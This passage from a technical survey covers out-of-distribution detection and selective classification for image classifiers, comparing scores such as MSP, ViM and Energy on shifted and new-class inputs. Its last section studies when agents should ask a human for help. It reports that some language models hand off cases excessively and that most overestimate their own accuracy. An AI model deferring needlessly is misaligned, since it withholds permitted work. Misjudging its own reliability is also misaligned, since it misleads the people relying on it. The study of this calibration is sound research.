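*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* uses a different measure, which would sort some pictures differently. It separates an image's coarse content, such as large areas of light and dark, from its fine detail. Under its definition, covariate shift changes the fine detail that goes with a given coarse image but leaves the distribution of coarse images about the same. Slight graininess fits this definition well. A pencil sketch of a dog, the kind of example that makes people want to separate style from class, probably doesn't fit, because a mostly white page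 changes the coarse image too.

### The case for two separate axes

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) defend the distinction in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They describe a picture by its attributes, which can be as simple as color or as specific as the shape of a bird's beak. Semantic attributes determine the class, while covariate attributes can vary without changing it. Semantic shift and covariate shift are changes in the distributions of these two kinds of attributes. They treat the two shifts as independent, so a picture can show either one or both.

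Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognize cars by day. The system needs to detect that a bicycle is an unfamiliar kind of object when it encounters one. At night, the objects may be familiar, but its accuracy will probably fall. They also point out that training makes a classifier sensitive to semantic attributes and insensitive to covariate ones, so there is reason to expect it to react differently to the two kinds of change.

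This gives a good answer to the puzzle about the cat. If the people who wrote the class list treat dogs and cats as different classes, a cat is a new-class input, even if the network learned only "animal" and the cat is therefore hard to detect. This answer requires a clear class list, as Wang and colleagues accept. They consider small datasets like CIFAR, which have no explicit taxonomy, poorly suited to defining semantic shift. They prefer benchmarks built on a taxonomy, such as a set of 200 bird species in which each species' attributes determine how hard it should be to tell from the familiar ones.

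The answer to the sorites argument is similar. Two different classes can look very similar, as some edible and poisonous mushrooms do. Measuring visual distance isn't enough to find the boundary between them, but a mushroom expert can often tell which is which.

The axes are easier to separate in a description than in a network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with outlier exposure got better at detecting most sets of new-class pictures but less accurate on shifted pictures of familiar classes. Improving a system along one axis may therefore make it worse along the other.

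Wang and colleagues concede that no single way of describing distribution shift is best. Ideally, they want classifiers to handle covariate shift, but they also want to detect it when it lowers accuracy. To measure both, they propose "outlier-aware accuracy", which counts a decision on a shifted input as correct if the system accepts an input the classifier gets right or rejects one it gets wrong. In the earlier stream of 1,000 inputs, where the classifier gets 210 of the 300 shifted inputs right, accepting all 300 would score 70% on those inputs and rejecting them all would score 30%. So Wang and colleagues, who defend the line between class and style, still use the line between right and wrong to grade how a system treats shifted inputs.

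### Right answers that are only luck

Averly and Chao judge each input by whether the classifier's answer turned out to be right, so a lucky guess counts as a success.

Suppose 100 photographs of deer and elk are too foggy to show for certain which animal is in each one. The classifier answers "deer" every time, with a 51% chance of being right on each picture. On average, 51 answers will be right, so under the rule, the filter should accept those 51 pictures and reject the other 49. No score can separate the two groups, because the pictures don't contain the information needed to tell them apart. The filter would break the rule an average of 49 times if it accepted all 100 pictures and 51 times if it rejected them all.

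Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, work out how much such ambiguity lowers a filter's accuracy. They compare a real filter with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a classifier has overall accuracy a and the filter accepts a share c of the inputs, the ideal filter's accuracy on accepted inputs is 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. If each filter accepts 51 of the foggy pictures, all 51 answers are right with the ideal filter, but only about 26, or 51%, are right on average with a real one. The gap is 49 percentage points, and a better score would not reduce it.

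Some groups with 51% accuracy are different. Suppose a classifier gets 51 of 100 clear sketches right. A person could label them all correctly, so the sketches contain enough information, and a better score might find the errors. We can't tell from realized correctness alone whether a poor result comes from a bad score or an impossible task.

### Right answers from a shortcut

A classifier can also be right for a reason that will soon fail. In an example from *Out-of-distribution detection with non-semantic exploration*, the training pictures show dogs, horses and cats in front of parks and houses. If the dogs are mostly in parks and the cats mostly in front of houses, the classifier can tell them apart by the background. A filter that relies on the same background will treat a picture of a person in front of a house as familiar.

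Each answer is still clearly right or wrong. "Cat" is right for a cat in front of a house and wrong for a dog in front of one, so the rule would accept the first picture and reject the second. But if engineers choose a confidence score using test pictures with the same backgrounds as the training pictures, nearly all the answers will be right, and a house will look like good evidence that the answer can be trusted. The score will then give high confidence to "cat" for the dog in front of the house, where relying on the background gives the wrong answer.

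A filter for new classes can fail because of the same shortcut, as in the example of the person in front of the house. But it should reject that person whatever features the classifier relies on, while a filter for errors must also detect when those features will lead the classifier to mislabel a dog or cat.

### Wrong and disputed labels

A wrong label in the test set can make a correct answer count as an error. Suppose a classifier is correct on 950 of 1,000 test pictures, and annotators mislabeled 40 of the 1,000 at random. The classifier will be correct on about 38 of those 40, so the test will record about 88 errors, 38 of which are actually correct answers. The test would penalize a perfect filter for accepting those 38. The problem gets relatively worse as classifiers improve, because real errors become rarer while wrong labels stay just as common.

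Wrong labels in the training data can make new-class inputs harder to detect. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers, most of them on partly wrong labels, and tested 20 detection scores on each, using clean test labels. One set of CIFAR-10 training labels came from a majority vote among three crowd workers, and about 9% of those labels were wrong. Training on this set cut the median AUROC for telling ordinary inputs from new-class ones by more than 5%.

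Training on bad labels also makes filters worse at detecting new classes. The classifiers made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and most of the scores barely separated those mistakes from new classes. For MSP, the median AUROC on that comparison was about 50%, similar to what Cen and colleagues had found. Label errors scattered evenly at random usually did more harm than the crowd workers' real errors at the same rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when label errors are concentrated in certain classes or kinds of picture, a network can learn to make less confident predictions there.

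Some labels are disputed rather than wrong because, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note, some images are ambiguous even to careful experts. If two doctors disagree about which of two listed diseases an X-ray shows, the classifier's answer is right according to one and wrong according to the other. The line between familiar and new classes is easier to draw here, because the doctors agree that the disease is on the list. Identifying errors would require knowing which disease it is.

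### A target that moves with the model

Under realized correctness, retraining or replacing a classifier also changes which inputs the filter should reject. Averly and Chao report that ResNet-50 was right on 36.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and CLIP-ResNet50 on 60.6%, so the decision to accept or reject must differ on at least 24.4% of the 30,000 pictures, or about 7,300. It could differ on many more, since CLIP-ResNet50 may have been wrong on some pictures that ResNet-50 got right. Even for two classifiers that are each 90% accurate, the decision can differ on up to 20% of inputs.

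This was Kim and colleagues' reason for preferring AURC to AUROC. If one detector gets an AUROC of 85% with an old classifier and another gets 80% with a new one, the second detector may still be better, because the new classifier's errors may be harder to spot. To compare the detectors, researchers should run both on the same classifier. To compare whole systems, they can count how many right and wrong answers each system accepts on the same inputs.

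The line between familiar and new classes doesn't change when engineers retrain on the same class list. If they add a class, it changes predictably. Once the ecologists add wolverines to the list, the filter should accept pictures of wolverines. The line between right and wrong answers is harder to predict, because nobody can tell from a retraining plan which pictures of deer in fog the new model will classify correctly.

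### Replacing right and wrong with a probability

Several of these difficulties become smaller if the filter judges how likely an answer is to be right, instead of whether it turns out to be right. With f(x) for the classifier's answer and y for the true class, the rule becomes:

accept x if P(f(x) = y | x) ≥ t

Rabanser and Papernot use this probability to define the ideal order in which a filter should accept inputs. The cutoff t depends on how harmful errors are and how burdensome it is to ask for help, so it should be chosen as part of designing the whole system. If t is 90%, the filter should reject all 100 foggy pictures, including the 51 or so that the classifier would have got right. The filter no longer has to predict which guesses will be lucky, and rejecting a lucky guess no longer counts as a mistake.

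Using the probability of being right also makes the target more stable. Suppose retraining changes the classifier's answer on a foggy picture from "deer" to "elk". Under realized correctness, whether the filter should reject the picture reverses. But the probability of being right only falls from 51% to 49%, so the filter should reject the picture both times. On a clear picture, retraining can turn a reliable answer into a reliable mistake, and then the filter's decision should change.

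The line between right and wrong answers can also be drawn when labels are disputed. If 60% of qualified doctors would give an X-ray the same diagnosis as the classifier, the classifier's answer has a 60% chance of matching a randomly chosen doctor's label. This measure is unreliable if most doctors make the same mistake, because the classifier can learn the mistake and match their labels.

The filter also doesn't need to decide whether an unclear animal belongs to a new class. If the animal has an 80% chance of being on the list, and the classifier has a 90% chance of naming it correctly if it is, the answer has a 72% chance of being right.

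Even after the change, the filter can accept inputs that the classifier gets right by luck. In the earlier example of ink-covered skin lesions, the answer "benign" always has a 90% chance of being right, so a filter with t at 90% would accept every picture. Anthony and colleagues' objection to ill-posed inputs therefore still applies when one class is much more common than the others. A higher cutoff would reject these pictures, but also clear pictures on which the classifier has the same 90% chance of being right.

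Estimating the probability that an answer is right is also hard. Engineers often rescale scores to match observed accuracy, so that, for example, about 90% of answers scored 90% are right. Rabanser and Papernot show that this rarely helps a filter choose between inputs, because it hardly changes their order. If a misclassified sketch scores 95% and a correctly classified one 84%, rescaling might lower these scores to 70% and 60%, but the filter would still accept the wrong answer first. Rescaling does make a cutoff such as 90% meaningful, but to put the right answer first, the filter needs new information, such as richer features or the predictions of several models.

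Shortcuts remain a problem because the probability that a label is right depends on where the pictures come from. "Cat" may be right for 99% of the animals in front of houses in the training data but for only half of them in another town. A confidence score of 99% will be badly overconfident there. Rabanser and Papernot treat distribution shift as a source of error separate from ambiguity and poor ranking. Without labeled pictures from the new town, engineers cannot directly tell that the figure has fallen to half.

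## What existing scores do with correctly classified shifted inputs

A deployed filter can only compare a score with a threshold, so a rule about what to reject is of little use unless some score comes close to approximating it. Under four of the five definitions, the filter should accept a correctly classified sketch of a dog, so its score needs to stay high on such inputs, but most existing scores drop on them.

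### How many correct answers the filters discard

In 2023, Yang and colleagues set each score's threshold so that the filter rejected 75% of *ImageNet-OOD*, a dataset of pictures that show new classes in roughly the style of the training photographs. They then counted how many correctly classified pictures fell below the same threshold.

| Score | What it uses | Correct ordinary pictures discarded | Correct corrupted pictures discarded (ImageNet-C) | Correct renditions discarded (ImageNet-R) |
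|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Confidence | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | The largest logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | All the logits | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | Logits, after capping unusually large features | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | Logits and features | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class average | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training pictures | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

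MSP does best on both kinds of shifted picture, but it still discards more than half of the correct answers on corrupted ones. ViM, which adds to the logits a measure of unusual features like the one in SIRC, is only four points worse than MSP on ordinary pictures, so a test without shifted inputs would not show most of the difference between them.

In the earlier stream of 1,000 inputs, the classifier gets 570 ordinary and 210 shifted inputs right. If the shifted inputs behave like renditions, MSP discards about 103 of the correctly classified ordinary inputs and 88 of the shifted ones, or 191 correct answers. ViM discards about 127 and 144, or 271. An engineer who used ViM to reject only new classes would therefore lose more correct answers than a perfect filter for shifted inputs would discard, which is 210, and ViM would still let through 25 of the 100 new-class inputs. If the shifted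 inputs behave like corrupted photographs, the totals rise to about 215 for MSP and 306 for ViM.

A looser threshold would reject fewer correctly classified inputs, but it would also detect fewer inputs from new classes. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary images, MSP on a ResNet-50 already accepts 77% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, which come from new classes, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

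### Why style moves some scores more than others

The last layer of a classifier turns a feature vector h into logits z = Wh + b, where W and b are fixed after training. If a change of style adds δ to h, the logits change by Wδ. If this lowers every logit by the same amount, MSP stays the same because it depends only on the gaps between logits. For example, if the style lowers made-up logits of 10, 4 and 3 to 7, 1 and 0, MSP stays at 99.7%, but Max-Logit and the energy score both fall by 3.

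A score based on distance can change even when the logits don't, because it also depends on directions that the classifier ignores. Suppose a network has two features. The first, s, separates dogs from cats and gives logits of 2s for dog and −2s for cat. The second records how much a picture looks like a line drawing. Photographs of dogs cluster around (2, 0) and those of cats around (−2, 0).

| Picture | Features | MSP | Squared distance to the nearest cluster |
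|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog | (1.8, 3) | 99.9% | 9.0 |
| Photograph of a fox | (0.3, 0.5) | 77% | 3.1 |

MSP would reject the fox first, while a distance score would reject the sketch first. Real networks mix class and style in their features, which is presumably why MSP is also lower for many sketches.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 recognized a photograph of an ostrich with close to 100% confidence. After they zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognized it with 98% confidence. That confidence, which is the MSP score, was higher than on 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. On Energy, ViM and ReAct, the ostrich ranked above 99% of ImageNet-OOD before the zoom, but above only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%, respectively, afterwards. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP and Energy would accept the zoomed ostrich, while ViM and ReAct would reject it.

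One ostrich example is weak evidence, so they also compared renditions with new-class pictures that were about equally far from the training photographs. They measured distance with a separate network trained on a different collection. At equal distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions more readily than new-class pictures. For MSP, the difference was not statistically clear. Some of this flagging may be justified, since a ResNet-50 misclassifies most of the renditions in ImageNet-R. The table of discarded answers avoids this problem by counting only pictures that the classifier got right.

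Some of the scores' sensitivity to appearance doesn't come from training. Yang and colleagues computed seven scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any distribution, so a sound score should have an AUROC of about 50% on every set of pictures. The scores did on ImageNet-OOD, but they ranked heavily blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones and heavily noisy photographs as less unusual. Sharpness and noise evidently affect the scores through the network's structure alone. Filters' rejection of renditions must come from what the network learns, though, because the untrained networks tended to rank renditions as less unusual than ordinary photographs.

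### Better at new classes, worse at errors

Researchers adopted many of these scores because they beat MSP on earlier tests. One such test uses OpenImage-O, a set of new-class photographs from a different source than ImageNet. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, Max-Logit beat MSP there by 3.3 points of AUROC, ViM by 4.3, and ASH-B by 5.5. (ASH-B simplifies the features before scoring them.) On ImageNet-OOD, where the style of the pictures hardly changes, Max-Logit's lead shrank to 0.7 points, ViM's disappeared, and ASH-B fell 0.3 points behind MSP. Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the scores disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that looked like textures, and ASH-B pictures that contained text.

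Max-Logit's remaining lead over MSP does not make it a better safety filter. It scored 80.5% at telling ordinary pictures from new-class ones, against 79.8% for MSP. But when the filter also had to reject ordinary pictures that the network got wrong, Max-Logit scored 84.1%, against 86.9% for MSP. A breakdown by group explains the reversal.

| Pictures to accept | Pictures to reject | MSP | Max-Logit |
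|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ordinary | New-class | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Wrong ordinary | New-class | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correct ordinary | Wrong ordinary | 86.4% | 77.7% |

Max-Logit is no better at separating correctly classified pictures from pictures of new classes. Its whole advantage comes from the second row, and Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern with the energy score. Max-Logit loses almost nine points on a test for errors, which counts misclassified pictures as ones to reject.

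For example, suppose a photograph of two animals gets logits of 9 for dog, 8.5 for cat and 1 for horse, and a picture of a teapot gets 5, 2 and 1. Max-Logit scores the animal photograph higher, 9 to 5, but MSP scores the teapot higher, 94% to 62%, because the network splits its probability for the animal photograph between dog and cat. If the correct label for that photograph is "cat", the network is wrong about both pictures, and ranking one above the other doesn't help a safety filter.

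The choice of rule matters even more when the test includes shifted inputs. If a filter should accept every rendition and reject ImageNet-OOD, MSP has an AUROC of 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing. If it should accept only the renditions that the network gets right, the same scores on the same pictures give 76.1%, which still means that MSP misorders almost a quarter of the pairs of one picture to accept and one to reject. ViM rises from 35.9% to 67.1%. MSP was the best of the nine scores in all five of Yang and colleagues' tests for errors.

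### What a classifier's features and logits can reveal

*Wrong Questions*, our short name for the 2025 paper, argues that better scores of this kind will not solve the problem because they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from the training features, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which of its classes to choose.

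In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks and reached about 95% accuracy. When it was then tested on pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Even when the features contain the difference, a distance score cannot identify which directions matter. The researchers compared the features of ImageNet photographs with those of a given new-class set and kept only the most useful directions. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. To choose the right directions, an engineer would have to know in advance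 which new classes would appear. Style presents the same problem, because nobody can tell from the training photographs alone which directions a future sketch's features will shift along.

Scores based on logits also did little better than chance at detecting a set of striped textures that belong to no ImageNet class, because networks trained on ImageNet were very confident about them. The same networks were often unsure about ordinary photographs that contained objects from several ImageNet classes. The scores separated those photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

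The striped textures are a problem under every definition, because the filter should reject them. The crowded photographs are less of a problem for a filter meant to catch errors. Such a filter needs to measure something close to doubt about which label is right, and the classifier may well get a photograph with several possible labels wrong.

One language experiment shows how much the paper's verdict depends on the definition. The researchers used BART, a language model trained to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They counted sentence pairs written from image captions as out-of-distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pairs, MSP accepted 95.6% of the caption pairs, and the researchers treated this as a failure. But the caption pairs, from a dataset called SNLI, have the same three labels as the training data, so they are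 shifted inputs. Under four of the five definitions, the filter should accept every pair that BART labels correctly.

*Wrong Questions* also examines several common remedies:

- **Averaging several networks.** Their disagreement reflects how little data they have seen, so it shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even though new classes are just as likely to appear.
- **Adding a class for everything else.** One network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in "other" but could not do the same for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
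- **Modeling how common each input is.** By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is out-of-distribution depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), and a model of ordinary data supplies only p(x). Suppose ordinary inputs are centered at 0 and new ones at 2. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be new.
- **Using larger networks.** The largest one tested, a version of DINOv2 that learned from a huge collection of internet pictures, still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD when MSP accepted 95% of ordinary photographs.

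For the largest network, the researchers also trained a linear classifier on labeled features of both kinds of picture, which no deployed filter could do. Its AUROC was still below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

### Training a network to be unsure

Outlier exposure changes the network instead of the score, by training it to be unsure about pictures from outside its classes. In the *Wrong Questions* test, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 10% on shifted pictures, which included corrupted photographs and pictures of the same classes from two other collections. A filter can't recover the lost correct answers because the network no longer gives them.

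Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, offer a theoretical explanation. They prove a lower limit on a network's loss on shifted inputs:

E_shift ≥ C − √2 · √(L_new − log K) − 2d

L_new measures how far the network's predictions on new-class inputs are from an even spread over its K classes. When they are perfectly even, L_new equals log K and the middle term disappears, which raises the limit on E_shift. C is a constant, and d measures how differently networks of this kind can behave on shifted and new-class inputs. When d is small, training a network to be less confident on unknown animals also makes it less confident on noisy dogs, which is the conflict TrustLoRA is designed to avoid. When d is large, the limit is too low to be informative. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is usually small enough for the limit to matter, because new classes are so varied that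 some will resemble shifted inputs.

In their experiments, the harm was large for small pictures and almost zero for larger ones. The shifted inputs here are ordinary test pictures with random noise added. The last column gives the share of new-class pictures that the filter accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

| Familiar classes | Training | Accuracy on noisy pictures | New-class pictures accepted |
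|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 56.3% | 12.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Outlier exposure | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | DUL | 75.6% | 49.1% |

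On ImageNet, outlier exposure did not reduce accuracy, but it did little to help detect new classes. On CIFAR-10, much of the benefit came with little loss of accuracy. In a separate comparison, giving outliers a very small weight in the training loss cut the share of new-class pictures accepted from 35% to 8% and raised the error rate on noisy pictures from 10% to 14%. A weight a thousand times larger cut the share accepted only slightly further, to 6%, and raised the error rate to 19%.

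Zhang and colleagues' own method is decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL). The network outputs a positive number for each class, and each number divided by their sum is that class's probability. Outputs of 9 and 1 give a 90% probability of "dog", and so do outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, but the smaller total indicates less evidence behind the prediction. DUL trains the network to produce a smaller total on outliers while keeping its class probabilities about the same. The network can then assign "dog" a 90% probability and still flag the picture as unfamiliar.

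This protects the classifier's accuracy, but the filter may still withhold correct answers from the user. If a noisy picture of a dog also gets a small total, the filter will reject it even though the network still labels it correctly. The table doesn't include such rejections. DUL also needs outliers for training. Noise is a much milder change than turning a photograph into a sketch.

### Changes of camera and lighting

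Most of these tests alter digital files. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, instead displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on and off, varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs, some so dark or bright that the object is not visible.

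Baek and colleagues compared a network's accuracy with its average score under each of 54 combinations of light and camera settings. The two must rise and fall together for a filter to track the classifier's errors. They mostly did with MSP and ODIN, but the relationship was weaker with ReAct, ASH and ViM. ViM's scores rose sharply as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many pictures that the network got wrong. Yet ViM beat the other four scores on five sets of pictures from new classes.

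ViM rejects too many correctly classified images on ImageNet-R and accepts too many misclassified ones among badly exposed photographs. Both failures are consistent with a score that depends more on an image's appearance than on whether the classifier is right.

Baek and colleagues' results also suggest that a system that controls the camera could retake a rejected picture instead of sending it to a person. A ResNet-50 got only 32% of the photographs right with the camera's automatic exposure, but 80% with the best manual settings. Baek and colleagues used the correct labels to find those settings, so a system without the labels would probably get less than 80%. Some of the best pictures for the network were so bright that a person would have trouble recognizing the object, so a person's judgment that a picture is unreadable does not reliably predict that the network will get it wrong.

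### Confident mistakes

MSP does fairly well in these comparisons, but it has a serious weakness in that it gives some wrong answers very high confidence. Selective classification is an older name for withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) studied errors on ordinary, shifted and new-class inputs together. They describe this combination as new to the field, although Guérin and colleagues and Averly and Chao had already tested it under other names. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still calls covariate shift an underexplored challenge for selective classification.

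Liang and colleagues point out that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant can change how MSP ranks inputs, even though the predicted classes stay the same. Suppose one input has a single close rival class, whose logit is 1 below the top, and another has five close rivals, each 1.5 below. MSP is 73% for the first input and 47% for the second. Multiplying all the logits by 4 raises these to 98.2% and 98.8%, which reverses the order. Liang and colleagues propose using the gap between the two largest logits instead. This gap is 1 for the first input and 1.5 for the second, and the second stays larger however the logits are scaled.

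They tested this on EVA, a network with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet, using ordinary photographs and photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. They ranked all the pictures by score and measured the error rate among the top-ranked ones. They averaged that rate over every cutoff up to the top tenth, and separately over every cutoff up to the full set.

| Score | Average error rate, up to the top tenth | Average error rate, up to the full set |
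|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.24% | 4.8% |
| KNN | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| MSP | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| ViM | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Energy | 12.8% | 11.1% |

Among the pictures that EVA was most confident about, MSP accepted almost 20 times as many errors as the logit gap. KNN, one of the worst scores in Yang and colleagues' experiments, also beat MSP on these pictures. MSP may therefore not be the safest choice for a system that should answer only when it is very likely to be right.

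The advantage did not carry over to two natural shifts. On camera-trap pictures from new locations, the top-tenth figure was 1.4% for MSP and 1.8% for the logit gap. On product reviews by new users, it was 1.9% for MSP and 1.8% for the logit gap. Most of the scores designed for OOD detection did badly on the camera-trap pictures, where Energy reached 36%. Liang and colleagues compared only rankings and left open how to choose a threshold for shifted inputs.

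New classes that closely resemble familiar ones cause another kind of confident mistake. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on half of the species or aircraft types in a collection and tested them on the other half. A classifier may give the label C-47 a probability near 1 for an aircraft type that was not in its training data, because softmax only compares the training classes with each other.

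Better features can make MSP accept a larger share of high-confidence pictures from new classes. On aircraft, Chen and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with DINOv2, which raised the share of pictures from familiar classes that the system accepted and classified correctly from 10% to 50%. But among new-class pictures with at least 90% confidence, the share that MSP accepted rose from 48% to 87%. DINOv2 was more confident than the ResNet-50 on both familiar and new classes.

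They then set the thresholds so that every score rejected the same share of familiar pictures. EGUR-A, their own method, accepts a prediction only if the picture is close enough to the training pictures of the predicted class and clearly closer to them than to those of other classes. It combines these checks with a measure like the one ViM adds to the logits.

| New-class pictures accepted | MSP | ViM | EGUR-A |
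|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all | 9.7% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Birds, confidence of at least 90% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft, all | 11.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Aircraft, confidence of at least 90% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, all | 24.1% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| ImageNet, confidence of at least 90% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

The high-confidence rows put MSP at a disadvantage by design because they select the pictures MSP is least likely to reject. The rows for all new-class pictures are a fairer comparison, and there ViM beats MSP on aircraft and ImageNet but not on birds. At these thresholds, the methods also reject many familiar pictures. On aircraft, each method rejected 70% of them.

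Chen and colleagues did not test shifted inputs. EGUR-A may well discard many correctly labeled sketches, because a sketch of a dog can be far from every training photograph of a dog. The extra evidence that helps it detect an unfamiliar aircraft is the same kind that made ViM reject renditions.

### Current vision-language models

The rates of discarded correct answers were measured on classifiers trained on ImageNet, and nobody appears to have published a re-test on current vision-language or multimodal models. *OODBench*, from February 2026, tests how well vision-language models answer questions about shifted pictures, but it doesn't test filters that reject inputs.

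The closest evidence comes from Adaloglou and colleagues, who tested a large CLIP model on ImageNet-OOD in 2025. A version of MSP that compares a picture with the class names reached an AUROC of 89.7%, about ten points above the average for Yang and colleagues' convolutional networks. ClusterMine, a newer method, reached 91.5%. As in the older experiments, the newer method gained little over the simple one on this dataset.

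Their results on shifted pictures suggest that such models discard far fewer right answers. ClusterMine rejected 62% of new-class pictures while accepting 95% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, so it discarded right answers on at most 5% of the renditions. In the 2023 experiments, MSP discarded 41.9% of the correctly classified renditions. The comparison is rough, because MSP's threshold rejected 75% of new-class pictures and ClusterMine's figure is an average over six new-class sets, several of them easier than ImageNet-OOD. CLIP had also probably seen many drawings in training.

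## Which definition should decide when an agent asks for help

An agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as a robot that clears a table or a coding assistant that edits a company's files. Many agents can ask a mentor (a person or trusted system) to make a decision for them. An agent's deference trigger is the rule it uses to decide when to ask. Any of the five definitions could serve as that rule. For example, an agent could ask about everything that looks unfamiliar, only about new kinds of object, or only when it would otherwise make a mistake.

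Each request for help takes some of the mentor's time, and each error the agent makes without asking does some harm. A good rule for when to ask keeps the total of the two low.

### What a request is worth

Let a request cost 1 and an error cost L, and suppose that the mentor is always right. If the agent has a probability p of making an error, acting costs p × L on average, so asking pays when:

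p × L > 1

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this rule minimizes expected loss if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − 1/L, which is 75% when L is 4 and 99% when L is 100. They also prove that a consistent bias in the estimate raises the expected loss. For example, if L is 4 and an agent with a 70% chance of being right estimates 80%, it will act when it should ask.

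An agent rarely has the value of p for a single input, but it may have a score that sorts inputs roughly by p. Take the 300 shifted inputs in the earlier stream of 1,000, of which the classifier gets 90 wrong. Accepting them all gives a loss of 90L, and asking about them all gives a loss of 300. Suppose a correctness score flags 54 of the 90 misclassified inputs and 42 of the 210 correctly classified ones. An agent that asks only about the flagged inputs makes 96 requests and 36 errors, for a total loss of 96 + 36L.

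| Cost of an error (L) | Accept all | Ask when flagged | Ask about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 135 | 150 | 300 |
| 4 | 360 | 240 | 300 |
| 10 | 900 | 456 | 300 |

Accepting everything is best when L is below 1.78, using the score to decide when to ask is best between 1.78 and 5.67, and asking about everything is best above 5.67. The classifier gets 54 of the 96 flagged inputs wrong (56%), so asking about them is better than accepting them once L exceeds 96/54, or 1.78. It gets 36 of the 204 unflagged inputs wrong (18%), so asking about those is better once L exceeds 204/36, or 5.67.

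An agent designed only to avoid harmful errors will therefore ask about every shifted input if errors are serious and its score is weak, but it need not ask about ordinary inputs as well. The classifier gets 30 of the 600 ordinary inputs wrong, so without a score for them, asking about all of them is worthwhile only when L is above 20. When L is between 5.67 and 20, the best policy is to ask about every shifted input and no ordinary ones, as a filter that rejects every shift would.

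The limits move if the engineer changes the score's threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 85 of the 90 wrong inputs and 115 of the 210 right ones, for a total of 200 + 5L. This beats the first threshold when L is above 3.35, and it beats asking about everything until L reaches 20. A better score would also widen the range of L in which asking selectively gives the lowest total.

Under the cost rule, a change of style matters because it is evidence about p. That evidence is strong if the agent gets 30% of sketches wrong and weak if it gets 2% wrong.

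### Estimating the chance of error

Language-model agents differ widely in how readily they ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks with recorded human decisions, such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan or a guest canceled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied that accuracy to estimate the point at which each model passed half of its cases to a person.

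That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so the model would tend to hand off more than half of its cases even if the hint were always right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the result. The prompts did not specify how serious an error would be, so none of the cutoffs was wrong in itself. But an engineer who swaps one model for another may get a very different cutoff without meaning to.

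Without the hint, a model's willingness to act implied an estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

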